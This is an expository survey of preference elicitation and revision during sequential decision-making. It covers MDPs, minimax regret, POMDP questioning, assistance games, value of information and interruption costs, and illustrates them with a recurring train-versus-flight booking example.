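# Asking for and revising user preferences while a decision process is running

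## Why preferences are often unfinished when a task begins

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants, through questions, choices, examples or corrections, so that a system can act for them. A travel site does this with a form, while a human assistant asks questions and usually keeps asking as the arrangements take shape. Decision theorists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied elicitation mostly as something that happens before any action. The person states what they want, and the system works out the best plan and then carries it out. Alternatively, the system can keep asking while it works, let the user check and change what they asked for, and adjust its next steps.

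### Sequential decisions and what the user wants from them

Tasks like these are sequential decisions, in which each choice changes the options for later ones. Once an agent has bought a train ticket, a hotel near the station makes sense, and switching to a flight costs more than the airfare.

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states *s* (which tickets the agent has bought, how much money remains) and actions *a* (buy this ticket, search again, ask the user). Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. A reward measures how good it is to take action *a* in state *s*. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

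The user comes in through the reward. A common simplification treats it as a sum of weights times features:

R(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + …

Each feature *f* measures something the user may care about, such as price or travel time, and its weight *w* sets how much that feature counts. A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes, which the weights summarize. A goal is an outcome the user wants the task to achieve, such as being in Vienna by Friday noon, and is one kind of stated preference. If the system has the right weights, the remaining computation is well defined, though it may be hard, but the system often lacks those weights.

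The simplest remedy is to ask for every preference at the start. Faltings, Pu and Zhang (2005), in *Agile Preference Models based on Soft Constraints*, give the example of the travel site Travelocity, which asked about itinerary, times and airlines, then returned the flights that fitted the answers. This approach interrupts the user only once and lets the system plan the whole task around fixed preferences. Asking questions during the task takes more of the user's attention and may waste steps already taken, so it is worthwhile only when the value of information (the expected gain from learning an answer before acting) outweighs these drawbacks.

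Asking for preferences only once assumes that the user can give a final answer at that point. *Assessment of Multi-Criteria Preference Measurement Methods for a Dynamic Environment* (Lenz and Schoop, 2019) describes how this assumption fails in negotiations. Negotiators need measured preferences before the talks begin so that they can compare offers, but the talks then bring up new issues and information that make those measurements outdated.

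### Four reasons for changing a request

A mid-task revision is a change to stated goals, constraints or weights after the system has begun to act. Users make such changes because they left something out, said something wrong, learned something about the available options, or came to want something else.

People probably omit more of their preferences than most would guess. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) ran three studies in which people listed their objectives for a decision that mattered to them. Participants consistently left out nearly half of the objectives that they later identified as personally relevant. They rated the omitted objectives almost as important as the ones they had listed, which suggests that the gaps were not just minor objectives that are easier to recognise than to recall. The pattern appeared again in a real strategic decision at a high-tech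 firm. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) attribute the gaps to people not thinking broadly enough about the range of relevant objectives, and not thinking deeply enough within the range they do consider. Some preferences come to light only when a proposal violates them. For example, a traveller may not think to rule out an airport until an itinerary includes a change of planes there.

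Sincere users can misstate their preferences when they are asked the wrong question. Faltings and colleagues imagine a traveller who needs to arrive by 15:00, but the form asks for a departure time. She assumes that the trip takes about five hours with a change of planes, so she enters 10:00. A new direct flight leaves at 12:30 and lands at 14:30, but the system never offers it. Her objective is still to arrive by 15:00. She entered what decision analysts call a means objective, a guess about how to get what she wanted, because the form had no place for an arrival time.

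Learning about the options can change how users rank them without changing their underlying wishes. Someone looking for a flat prefers the city centre to the suburb of Morges, then reverses that ranking on finding out that Morges has the best school for the children. They cared about the children's schooling all along. Most formal models of rational action allow preferences to change because beliefs do, but they do so by fixing all the possible states and actions in advance. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues object in *Preference Change* that unforeseen possibilities often emerge during real decisions, and that preferences can also change with no specifiable change in belief.

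The last possibility is preference drift, in which a person actually changes their mind. Lenz and Schoop cite two psychological mechanisms for it. According to dissonance theory, negotiators value an outcome more highly after they have chosen it. According to reactance theory, an option becomes more attractive when a person is about to lose it. For example, a train may appeal to a traveller more when it has two seats left than when it is half empty, even though the journey is the same. Fatigue can also contribute to drift. Whether a system should follow the earlier preference or the later one is partly an ethical question.

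These cases are harder to separate than the list suggests. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest trip, sees a fourteen-hour itinerary, and says that travel time matters after all. She may have forgotten to mention time, she may have learned how slow cheap trips are, or she may have had no view about trading hours against money until she saw the itinerary. Which description fits depends on what one thinks a preference is.

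### The case that people build preferences as they choose

*The Construction of Preference* (1995), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, reviews two decades of experiments on how people form preferences. It opens with a joke about three baseball umpires, which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used earlier. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic concludes that the evidence best fits the third umpire's view, meaning that people form preferences in the process of stating them.

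Much of that evidence concerns preference reversals. In a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24, while the long shot gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had just chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. If choices and prices both reflected one underlying ranking, they should agree.

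The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible artefacts that might explain the reversals, including participants behaving oddly around psychologists. They designed experiments to remove these artefacts and still found reversals. A 1990 study by Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found that only 10% of the reversals came from people with circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The other 90% arose because the method of asking changed the answer, mainly by leading people to overprice the long shot. Asking for a price in dollars seems to draw attention to the dollar payoffs. When the researchers replaced cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

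The effect also appears outside gambling. Slovic describes a choice between two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% of respondents picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a choice of the programme that saved more lives. This is a problem for agent designers because "Which of these two trips do you want?" and "How much would you pay to arrive two hours earlier?" seem to measure the same weight, but may well produce different weights from the same person on the same afternoon.

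Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive consumer choice processes*, explain all this by limited mental capacity, which often leaves people without well-defined preferences in advance, so they assemble them with whatever strategy suits the task. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, argue that eliciting a preference is closer to architecture than to archaeology, because the interviewer helps to build a set of values rather than uncover a finished one. They therefore propose a "building code" of guidelines for avoiding faults in the construction.

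### The case for stable preferences that are hard to report

The experiments do not show that people start with no preferences. Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and he reports that two teams of economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People in those markets may have learned to report what they had wanted all along, or the markets may have trained them to be consistent. The result alone does not show which.

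Plott took the first reading, that people have stable tastes but discover them by experience. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017), in *Preference Discovery*, model this with an agent, Alice, who has a fixed utility function but does not know its parameters. She chooses by her current estimates and corrects the estimate for a good only after consuming it often enough. Her choices look unstable while she learns and then settle down. They can still be mistaken when they settle, because if Alice starts out wrongly believing that she dislikes something, she never tries it. The model predicts the most instability for goods that are expensive, rarely bought or varied in many ways, as many trips are. The experimental evidence cited for this theory is suggestive, showing that errors in repeated choices often shrink when people get feedback.

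The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson made a related argument in 2008, and Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, largely agreed with him. They argued that researchers had overstated the role of construction by relying on artificial tasks designed to produce it. They suggest that preferences are stable at a more general level than the product. A buyer may have a lasting disposition towards lifelike video games but no view on motion-sensitive controllers, which she has never seen. A published reply, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), answered that theories of construction had always allowed for stable preferences and that Simonson's notion of an "inherent" preference was unclear.

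Constructing preferences during a task need not be irrational either. In *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) note that the available options carry information. In one experiment, people set salaries for programmers who worked in a fictitious language. When they judged the candidates separately, they offered more to the one with better grades who had written 10 programs than to the one with weaker grades who had written 70. When they saw the two side by side, the order reversed, because they could now tell that 70 programs was a lot. A traveller similarly learns from her first page of fares which prices are high.

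The most plausible reading is that preferences are partly stable and partly constructed when someone asks for them. A traveller surely has a stable preference for paying less and arriving sooner. But she may have no number for how many euros an hour is worth to her on this trip until something makes her produce one, and the weights are supposed to represent that number. Both camps therefore have reason to let users revise their preferences, but they disagree about what a question does. On the discovery view, a question is a noisy measurement, and answers should get closer to the truth as the user gains experience. On the construction view, the wording and order of the questions help to shape the answer, so whoever designs the dialogue shares responsibility for the result.

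### A preference model that can change

Either way, a system has to start from a short list of wants, some of them wrong. Faltings and colleagues call a preference model "agile" if it meets two requirements:

- it permits decisions with an incomplete model, which contains only the preferences the user has actually expressed;
- it lets users add, retract and revise preferences in any order during the decision process.

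Working with an incomplete model of someone's preferences can be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person choosing among five objects who knows which one she likes best and so doesn't need to rank the other four.

Letting users revise their preferences in any order is harder. In classical decision analysis, a car buyer would first answer enough questions to give every colour a value, and if her criteria changed later, the questioning might have to start again. Faltings and colleagues instead store each preference separately as a soft constraint, a function that gives a score to a value or combination of values. If the buyer says she likes red, red gets 1. If she later notices that the car comes in black, which she prefers, black gets 2. If the system then proposes green and she dislikes it, green gets −1. The result is the same as if she had rated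 all three colours at the start, but she can withdraw her liking for red without changing the other scores, and she doesn't have to consider green unless the system proposes it.

The same device handles trade-offs. In their example of a flat search, four flats all score zero or less on the user's stated wishes for price, floor area and location. Increasing the weight on floor area from 20 to 30 raises one flat's score from 0 to 50. Adding a preference for Morges, because of the school, raises another's from −100 to 100. In the reward formula, features can be added, and any single weight can change while the others stay the same.

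Lenz and Schoop examined six existing elicitation methods and found that none provided for adding or dropping attributes partway through. Four could take in new comparisons when a user's preferences changed, but none had a way to delete the outdated ones, so the old answers would keep affecting the estimate.

Faltings and colleagues built their model into ISY-travel, a commercial planning tool that shows 30 itineraries, lets the user react to them (researchers call such a reaction a critique) and recomputes the list on request. They report that users found trips closer to their wishes, with less effort, than on sites like Travelocity, though they give no figures. Revision in such a tool is unusually easy because the user has not yet made a final choice. When an agent books as it goes, its past actions limit what it can still do or make a change costly.

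### A trip with two kinds of traveller

A small example has all the parts. An agent books a trip for a user who cares mainly about price (type P) or mainly about time (type T). It can book a night train or a flight, and each is worth a different amount to each type, on a single scale:

| | Worth to type P | Worth to type T |
|---|---|---|
| Night train | 10 | 2 |
| Flight | 4 | 10 |

Changing a booked ticket carries a penalty of 5 on the same scale. The two types weight price and travel time differently, and the agent does not know at first which type its user is.

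Suppose an agent books the night train and the user then writes, "Take the flight instead." The agent can't tell from this message alone why she wants the change. She may have forgotten to mention a meeting the next morning, or ticked "cheapest" on a form because no other option fit better. She may have just learned how late the train gets in, or simply changed her mind about sleeping on a train.

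## Acting while the user's preferences are only partly known

The agent can't interpret a message like that without some record of what the user might want. It also needs that record before she has written anything, to decide which ticket to book.

### A set of possible weights, or a belief about them

A system can keep every combination of weights that fits the user's answers so far. If she says she would pay €50 to arrive two hours earlier, the system deletes every combination under which she would refuse, and treats the rest as possible without ranking them. It can instead keep a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the combinations. Her answer then makes some combinations more probable and others less, and the system can allow for the chance that she misspoke.

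Suppose the trip agent gives type P a probability of 0.6 and type T 0.4, and assumes that 3% of answers are wrong. If the user says that time matters most, the probability of type P falls to about 0.04. If she then says that price matters most, it returns to 0.6. An agent that keeps a set of possible types instead would delete type P after the first answer and type T after the second, leaving the set empty.

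Each representation needs a rule for choosing a policy. Let V(π, w) be the total reward that policy π earns on average for a user with weights w. Regret is the value she loses when the agent follows π instead of the best policy for her:

regret(π, w) = [max over π′ of V(π′, w)] − V(π, w)

An agent that keeps a set W of possible weights can choose the policy whose worst regret is smallest. Decision theorists call this criterion minimax regret:

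min over π of [max over w in W of regret(π, w)]

An agent with a belief b can choose the policy with the highest expected utility, which counts each possible user in proportion to her probability:

max over π of Σ b(w) V(π, w)

For the two tickets, the figures are:

| | Regret if type P | Regret if type T | Worst regret | Expected utility (0.6 on P, 0.4 on T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night train | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6.8 |
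| Flight | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6.4 |

If an agent has to buy one ticket now, it buys the flight under minimax regret, because the flight's utility to the user is at most 6 below the best option's, while the train's could be 8 below. Under expected utility, it buys the train.

The two criteria disagree because only expected utility uses the 0.6 probability of type P. An agent using minimax regret would book the flight even if 95 out of 100 users were type P, which would serve most of them poorly. But expected utility favours the train only while the probability of type P is above 4/7, or about 0.57, so a small error in the estimate would reverse the choice. Expected utility is probably the better criterion when the system has good data on what its users tend to want. Minimax regret makes more sense when the probabilities are mostly guesses and the user needs a limit on how badly things can go.

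### Asking questions while working out the plan

Under either criterion, a system may find a good plan without knowing the exact weights. Benabbou and Perny (2017), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, use this to ask the user questions during planning. Their method works on a decision tree, in which some points are choices for the user and others are chance events with known probabilities. Each branch ends in an outcome, such as a profit. A policy specifies a choice at every decision point it can reach, so it gives each outcome *x* some probability *p*. The user values the policy at Σ p u(x), where *u* is her utility function. At the start, the system knows only that she prefers larger outcomes. U is the set of utility functions that fit her answers so far.

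A policy is possibly optimal if it is the best one for at least one utility function in U. The system can safely discard any other policy. To test a policy, it checks whether, for each function in U, some other policy does better. This can be a different policy for each function.

Testing whole policies one by one would take too long, so the algorithm uses backward induction, which starts from the last decisions and works towards the first. At each decision point it lists the plans for the rest of the task and prunes (deletes) those that are not possibly optimal. Pruning early is safe because any policy with a beatable ending can be improved by swapping in a better one. In some trees, however, every policy is possibly optimal, and the number of policies grows doubly exponentially with the depth of the tree. Pruning removes nothing from these trees, so Benabbou and Perny also ask the user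 questions.

Their algorithm does the following at each decision point:

1. It combines the plans it has kept from later decision points into a list of options.
2. It deletes the options that are not possibly optimal.
3. It computes the minimax regret of the remaining options. If this is above a threshold, it asks the user a question, narrows U and computes the regret again.
4. Once the regret is low enough, it keeps one option with the smallest worst regret and moves to an earlier decision point.

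The threshold is δ/η, where δ is the total loss the user will accept and η is the largest number of decisions on any path through the tree. Each decision can add at most δ/η to the loss, so the final policy is within δ of the best one.

In each question, the user chooses between an outcome *x* for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome in the tree with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, preferring *x* means u(x) is at least λ. The algorithm picks the outcome whose utility has the widest range of possible values and sets λ at the midpoint, so either answer halves that range. A tree with *n* nodes needs at most n⌈log₂(2n/δ)⌉ questions.

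In the paper's worked example, a tree with eight policies, pruning leaves three before the user answers any questions. Only one of the later decisions remains open. The first option pays 5 with probability 0.55 and 16 otherwise, while the second pays 19 with probability 0.95 and 3 otherwise. Most people would surely choose the second, but someone extremely averse to risk might value 5 almost as much as 19. The algorithm asks whether the user would rather have 5 for certain or an even chance of 20 or nothing. If she prefers the even chance, the algorithm drops the first option. This also settles the first decision in the tree, so no further questions are needed.

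Benabbou and Perny compared their algorithm with a two-stage procedure that first computes every possibly optimal policy and then asks questions. These are their average results for δ = 0.1:

| Depth of tree | Questions, interleaved | Seconds, interleaved | Questions, two-stage | Seconds, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.1 | 0.15 | 7.2 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 19.7 | 1.21 | 9.4 | 725.51 |
| 18 | 23.0 | 65.07 | unfinished after 5 hours | unfinished after 5 hours |

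About a minute of computing time is impressive for trees of depth 18, which have 2⁵¹¹ policies. The interleaved method saved computing time, but at depth 12 it asked the user about twice as many questions, presumably because it has to settle choices at points that the final policy never reaches.

The users in these tests were also simulated, and answered every question according to one fixed utility function. Real people might be less consistent about gambles, as the Las Vegas experiment suggests. Withdrawn answers are a more important problem for mid-task revision. Benabbou and Perny's proof that new answers never undo earlier pruning relies on U only shrinking. If the user withdraws an answer, U grows again, and the best policy may be one the algorithm has already deleted.

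### Unknown rewards in a Markov decision process

Decision trees are awkward for tasks that return to the same situation many times, such as searching for fares, waiting and searching again, but MDPs handle these loops easily. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply minimax regret to MDPs in which the system knows only an upper and a lower bound on each reward r(s, a). They describe a policy by the frequency f(s, a) with which it takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits counting for less. The policy's value is then Σ f(s, a) r(s, a).

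Regan and Boutilier's questions have the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?", with *b* at the midpoint of the current range. As in Benabbou and Perny's method, users can answer by comparing a guaranteed outcome with a gamble, and each answer halves one range. The methods differ in how they choose which range to halve. Benabbou and Perny choose the widest range among the outcomes at the current decision point. Regan and Boutilier multiply the width of each range by how often a policy would visit that state and take that action, both for the policy that currently has the smallest worst-case regret and for the policy that would beat it by the most. A state that neither policy visits therefore isn't worth asking about, however uncertain its reward is.

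On 20 randomly generated MDPs, each with 50 unknown rewards, the system found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. When it finished, the ranges for the unknown rewards still had 67.8% of their original total width. A simpler strategy that always asked about the widest range narrowed them to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, the system asked about only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action.

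Regan and Boutilier also tested maximin, the criterion that most researchers had used for MDPs with uncertain parameters. Maximin selects the policy whose worst possible value is highest, which can be overcautious. In the trip example, suppose the flight were worth 3 to type T instead of 10. A maximin agent would still book the flight, because the flight's worst value is 3 and the train's is 2. It would risk losing 6 for a type P user to gain 1 for a type T user. A minimax regret agent would book the train. In the experiments, the regret-based system had much lower regret than the maximin systems, and after the first few questions it even had better worst-case values.

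Fifty questions is still far more than most travellers would answer. Many real tasks would need fewer, because their rewards depend on a few weighted features and the system can ask about those weights. A harder problem is that people may be unable to judge a single reward in isolation. A traveller might call an airport hotel good only because it lets her catch an early flight, so her answer would include the value of catching the flight as well as the value of the hotel. Regan and Boutilier raise this problem but don't solve it.

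### Treating questions as actions

Neither of these methods puts a price on the user's time. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, does so by making each question an action with a cost. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent can't see the whole state and has to act on a belief about it. In Boutilier's model, the hidden part is the user's utility function. The agent can either ask a question *q*, at a cost c(q), or make a final decision, which ends the process. The value of having belief *b* is the larger of two quantities:

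- the expected utility of the best decision the agent could make now;
- the value of the best question, which is −c(q) + γ Σ Pr(r | q, b) V(b_r).

The sum runs over the user's possible responses *r*, b_r is the belief after hearing *r*, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for slightly less. The term V(b_r) includes the value of any further questions that the response makes worthwhile.

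Some questions are useful only in combination. In one of Boutilier's examples, a user likes two neighbouring items in a ring of six, but the system hasn't been told which two. For each pair of neighbours, there is a decision that gives her one of the two at random, which is worth about 0.95 if she likes that pair. A safe decision is worth about 0.75 whichever pair she likes. Even after the most helpful single answer, two pairs remain possible and the best random decision is worth only 0.725. A system that looks one question ahead therefore makes the safe decision without asking anything. If her answers are reliable, two or three questions, with a penalty of 0.02 each, would identify the pair.

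Averaging over possible users assumes that a unit of utility means the same for all of them. Boutilier acknowledges that this needs justification, and suggests that readers who doubt the assumption think of utility as money. Minimax regret depends on the same assumption. If each type's better ticket is worth 1 and its worse ticket 0, then both tickets have a maximum regret of 1 and the criterion no longer favours the flight.

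### Assistance games

Boutilier's system asks its questions, makes one decision and stops. Booking a trip takes many decisions, and what the user does between them may reveal what she wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. Researchers now call such models assistance games.

In this game, the robot and the human receive the same reward, which depends on the true value of a parameter θ that represents the user's weights. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a prior belief about it. At each step, both see the current state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. A question is one of the robot's possible actions, and an answer is one of the human's. The human's other actions are also evidence about θ. For example, if the user puts a nine o'clock meeting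 in her calendar for the morning after the journey, the agent should raise its probability for type T without asking her.

The shared payoff also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a user who values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she likes staples slightly more. On her own she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that saw two staples would make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. A robot that treats every action as the user's best attempt to satisfy her own preferences would misread this kind of teaching.

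Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies needs only the current state and the robot's belief about θ, because the belief summarises everything relevant from the conversation. They also consider a version in which the robot first learns from the human and then acts alone. No more information arrives in the second phase, so the robot's best policy is to act as if θ were equal to its average under the belief. This is the same expected-utility calculation as for the two tickets.

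### Why a question can wait

In the full game, the agent follows one policy for both learning and acting, with no separate learning phase, so it can delay a question until the answer would change what it does. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, discusses the advantages of this approach over learning the reward separately.

Suppose the trip agent has to reserve a hotel in Vienna today, and both types of user want the same one. Tickets go on sale tomorrow, and there is a 30% chance that a strike will cancel the night train before then. The agent could ask the user about price and time today, but if it waits until tomorrow, it will ask only in the 70% of cases where there is still a choice to make, and it will book the same tickets. If asking burdens the user at all, waiting has the higher expected value, so the agent doesn't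 need a special rule to make it wait. By contrast, a system that has to finish learning before it acts must ask today or not at all.

However, the agent should ask before it buys the ticket, because a change afterward costs 5. If the user will probably be asleep or on a plane when tickets go on sale, it is better to ask today. The policy will time the question correctly only if its designers included her availability in the model.

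### Is the computation feasible?

These models are much easier to write down than to solve. Boutilier's program needed more than three hours on a computer from the early 2000s for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, and the policy it produced often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Regan and Boutilier could compute minimax regret exactly only for small MDPs. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings. Scaling them up requires both an accurate model of how people behave and a way to find the best actions under uncertainty. Another version of the paper, *Scalably Solving Assistance Games*, describes these decision problems as intractable.

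Boutilier's program did most of its computation before interacting with any user, so it could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. Regan and Boutilier saved time by replacing their slowest step with a simpler approximate calculation, and the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%.

Cooperative games in which every player has private information are extremely hard to solve. In an assistance game, only the human has private information, namely θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this reduces the game to a POMDP whose number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. They concede that such a POMDP may still be very hard to solve. Their method also computes the human's policy along with the robot's, as if designers could program both, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". In *Provably Optimal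 Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a version in which the human and the assistant interact repeatedly, and give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for it.

These replies are convincing for tasks with a modest number of states and a known list of features, but less so for requests in ordinary language. There, the user may care about something missing from the list, and a faster algorithm can't find the right weight for a feature that the model doesn't contain.

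### What if the preferences are not fixed?

All of these models also assume that the user's preferences stay the same throughout the task. In Boutilier's POMDP the utility function never changes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as static. But people change their minds, and they may form some preferences only when they have to answer a question about them.

Defenders can reply that many apparent changes in preference leave the underlying preferences the same, as when the flat-hunter switched to Morges for its school. A model can include facts about schools in the state and keep θ fixed. This works only if θ describes what she cares about in general enough terms and the designers thought to include schools.

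In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) drop the assumption that the user knows θ. They study a robot that helps a person who is learning her own reward function from the rewards she receives. They point out that standard methods can fail here because they treat people's choices as roughly the best ones for their preferences. A traveller who has never taken a night train might book one just to find out whether she can sleep on it, so her booking is weak evidence that she likes night trains. The reward function is still fixed, however, so the model describes someone who discovers her preferences rather than constructs them.

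A more basic dispute is whether there is a true θ to learn. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argues that an assistance game contains a true reward function by construction, so the robot's best policy must treat what it sees as evidence about that function. The robot can't expect its belief to move in a direction it chooses, and this affects whether a system would gain by influencing the user's answers. The blog post *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* quotes this argument and replies that the problems remain until someone works out what human preferences are.

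Shah is right about the game, but the guarantee holds for a real user only if the model describes her well. Suppose she prefers the train on Monday, the flight on Tuesday and the train again on Wednesday. A model with a fixed θ has to treat some of these messages as errors or fit an odd preference for flying on Tuesdays, when she may simply have changed her mind twice. Allowing for more errors helps somewhat. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did best when it assumed the human was fairly reliable but not perfect. But if the robot treats every surprising message as noise, it will be slow to notice a real change. The alternative is to let θ vary over time, which Boutilier listed in 2002 as a challenge for later work.

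## Deciding whether and when to ask

Asking about a preference takes some of the user's attention, whether the preference is fixed or still forming. A travel agent that asks about everything saves the user little work, but one that never asks will sometimes buy the wrong ticket. In decision theory, a question is worthwhile if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of the interruption. The agent has to estimate both, and both change as the task goes on.

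### What an answer is worth

An answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. Let V(b) be the expected utility of the best action under belief *b*, and let b_y be the belief after the user gives answer *y* to question *q*. The value of information is the average improvement over all the answers she might give:

VOI(q) = Σ P(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent should ask if VOI(q) is greater than the cost of asking, c(q), on the same scale.

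In the trip example, the agent gives type P a probability of 0.6. If it books without asking, it takes the night train, which has an expected utility of 6.8. If it asks first and the user answers correctly, it always books the ticket worth 10 to her. The answer therefore raises expected utility by 10 − 6.8 = 3.2. If asking the question reduces utility by 1, the net gain is 2.2.

Now suppose the agent has already bought the train ticket. If it learns that the user is type P, it keeps the train, worth 10. If it learns that she is type T, it changes to the flight, worth 10 − 5 = 5 after the change penalty, which is still more than the 2 she would get from the train. The average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, so the answer is worth only 1.2 and the net gain from asking falls to 0.2. With a change penalty of 8 or more, the agent would have no reason to change the ticket whatever she said, so the answer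 would be worth nothing.

The value of an answer also depends on how unsure the agent is. Before booking, it peaks at about 3.4 when the probability of type P is 4/7, where the two tickets look equally good, and is only 0.4 at a probability of 0.95. If a question costs 1, the agent should ask whenever the probability lies between 1/6 and 7/8. Occasional user mistakes matter less. If 3% of her answers are wrong, an answer is worth 3.0 instead of 3.2.

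### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An assistant that offers help unprompted must also consider that the user may not want any. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a system that faced this problem. (Mixed initiative means that either the user or the system may ask, propose or interrupt.) LookOut read each email that a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability *p* that she wanted to schedule something. It made this estimate with a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then did nothing, asked her, or filled in an appointment without asking.

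To compare acting with doing nothing, let A stand for acting and G for the user having the goal:

EU(act) = p u(A, G) + (1 − p) u(A, not G)

EU(do nothing) = p u(not A, G) + (1 − p) u(not A, not G)

LookOut must decide whether to make an appointment for a user who wants one with probability *p*. Acting and doing nothing have equal expected value at a threshold *p\**, above which acting is better. If acting is worth 1 when she wants the appointment and 0 when she doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0.5 when she wants it and 1 when she doesn't, then *p\** is 2/3. If LookOut can also ask first, and asking is worth 0.8 in either case, it should do nothing when *p* is below 0.4, ask when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.8, and act when *p* is higher.

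These thresholds depend on the stakes and the user's situation. If an unwanted action is worth −1, perhaps because it means buying a non-refundable ticket, the agent should be 90% sure the user wants the action before taking it without asking. If the user is so busy that asking is worth only 0.6, asking is never the best choice, and the single threshold of 2/3 applies again.

A system can also avoid a risky guess by doing only part of the task. When LookOut couldn't identify the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user continue from there. Horvitz recommends doing less, but doing it correctly, when the system is uncertain. The trip agent could similarly find the best train and the best flight and leave the purchase to the traveler.

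### What an interruption costs the user

Asking users a question takes up their time and can also disrupt what they are doing. *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management* (Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey, 2005) summarises earlier research as showing that interruptions typically slow people down, increase their errors and worsen their mood. Waiting for a better moment to interrupt reduces the harm.

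In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey divided tasks into steps, predicted the mental load at each point, and interrupted people at different points. The timing affected people's emotional state. In *Effects of Instant Messaging Interruptions on Computing Tasks* (2000), people took longest to finish when a message arrived while they were evaluating something. They also took longer to deal with messages unrelated to the task, and longer to get back to work afterwards. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that people were more likely to forget what they were looking for if they were interrupted early in a search rather than late.

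Bailey and Konstan (2006) suggest that the gap between two tasks should be a good time to interrupt people, because they have freed the mental resources they used for one task and not yet committed them to the next. Task time alone may understate the harm of an interruption. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in a study subtitled *More Speed and Stress*, link interruptions to faster but more stressful work.

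These experiments interrupted people in the middle of their own work. A user who has delegated a trip is usually doing something else when the question arrives, so the best moment to ask depends on her work rather than on the agent's progress. The question will probably also be unrelated to what she is doing. Suppose that a meeting raises the burden of a question from 1 to 3, measured in the same units as the question's value. Asking a question with a value of 3.2 during the meeting gives a net gain of only 0.2. If the tickets will still be available in an hour, the agent can wait until the meeting ends and gain 2.2 instead.

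### Letting a language model estimate the value

Many current agents are language models that use tools such as browsers and booking systems. They don't come with an explicit belief or utility function from which to calculate the value of a question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, get the missing quantities by prompting the language model itself. At each turn, their method does the following:

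1. It has the model assign a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It generates a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it has the model predict how likely each answer is and how the probabilities would change after it.
4. It asks the question with the highest value minus cost, or acts if no question has a positive net value.

Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information method on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a patient, predicting which of three flights a user would choose, and shopping from requests with details removed. They compared it with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide for itself, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. On the flight task, GPT-4.1 earned a reward of 0.36 with the method after about 1.5 questions on average, the same reward as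 when it asked four questions every time.

The method also adjusted to the stakes. A correct animal was worth 1 and a correct diagnosis 10. In one animal game, it stopped when the model was only 55% confident, because the estimated value of another question did not exceed the penalty for asking it. In one medical case, the model was wrongly 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome. A 90% confidence threshold would have ended the questioning there, but the estimated value of another question was still high, so the method continued and reached the correct diagnosis, constipation.

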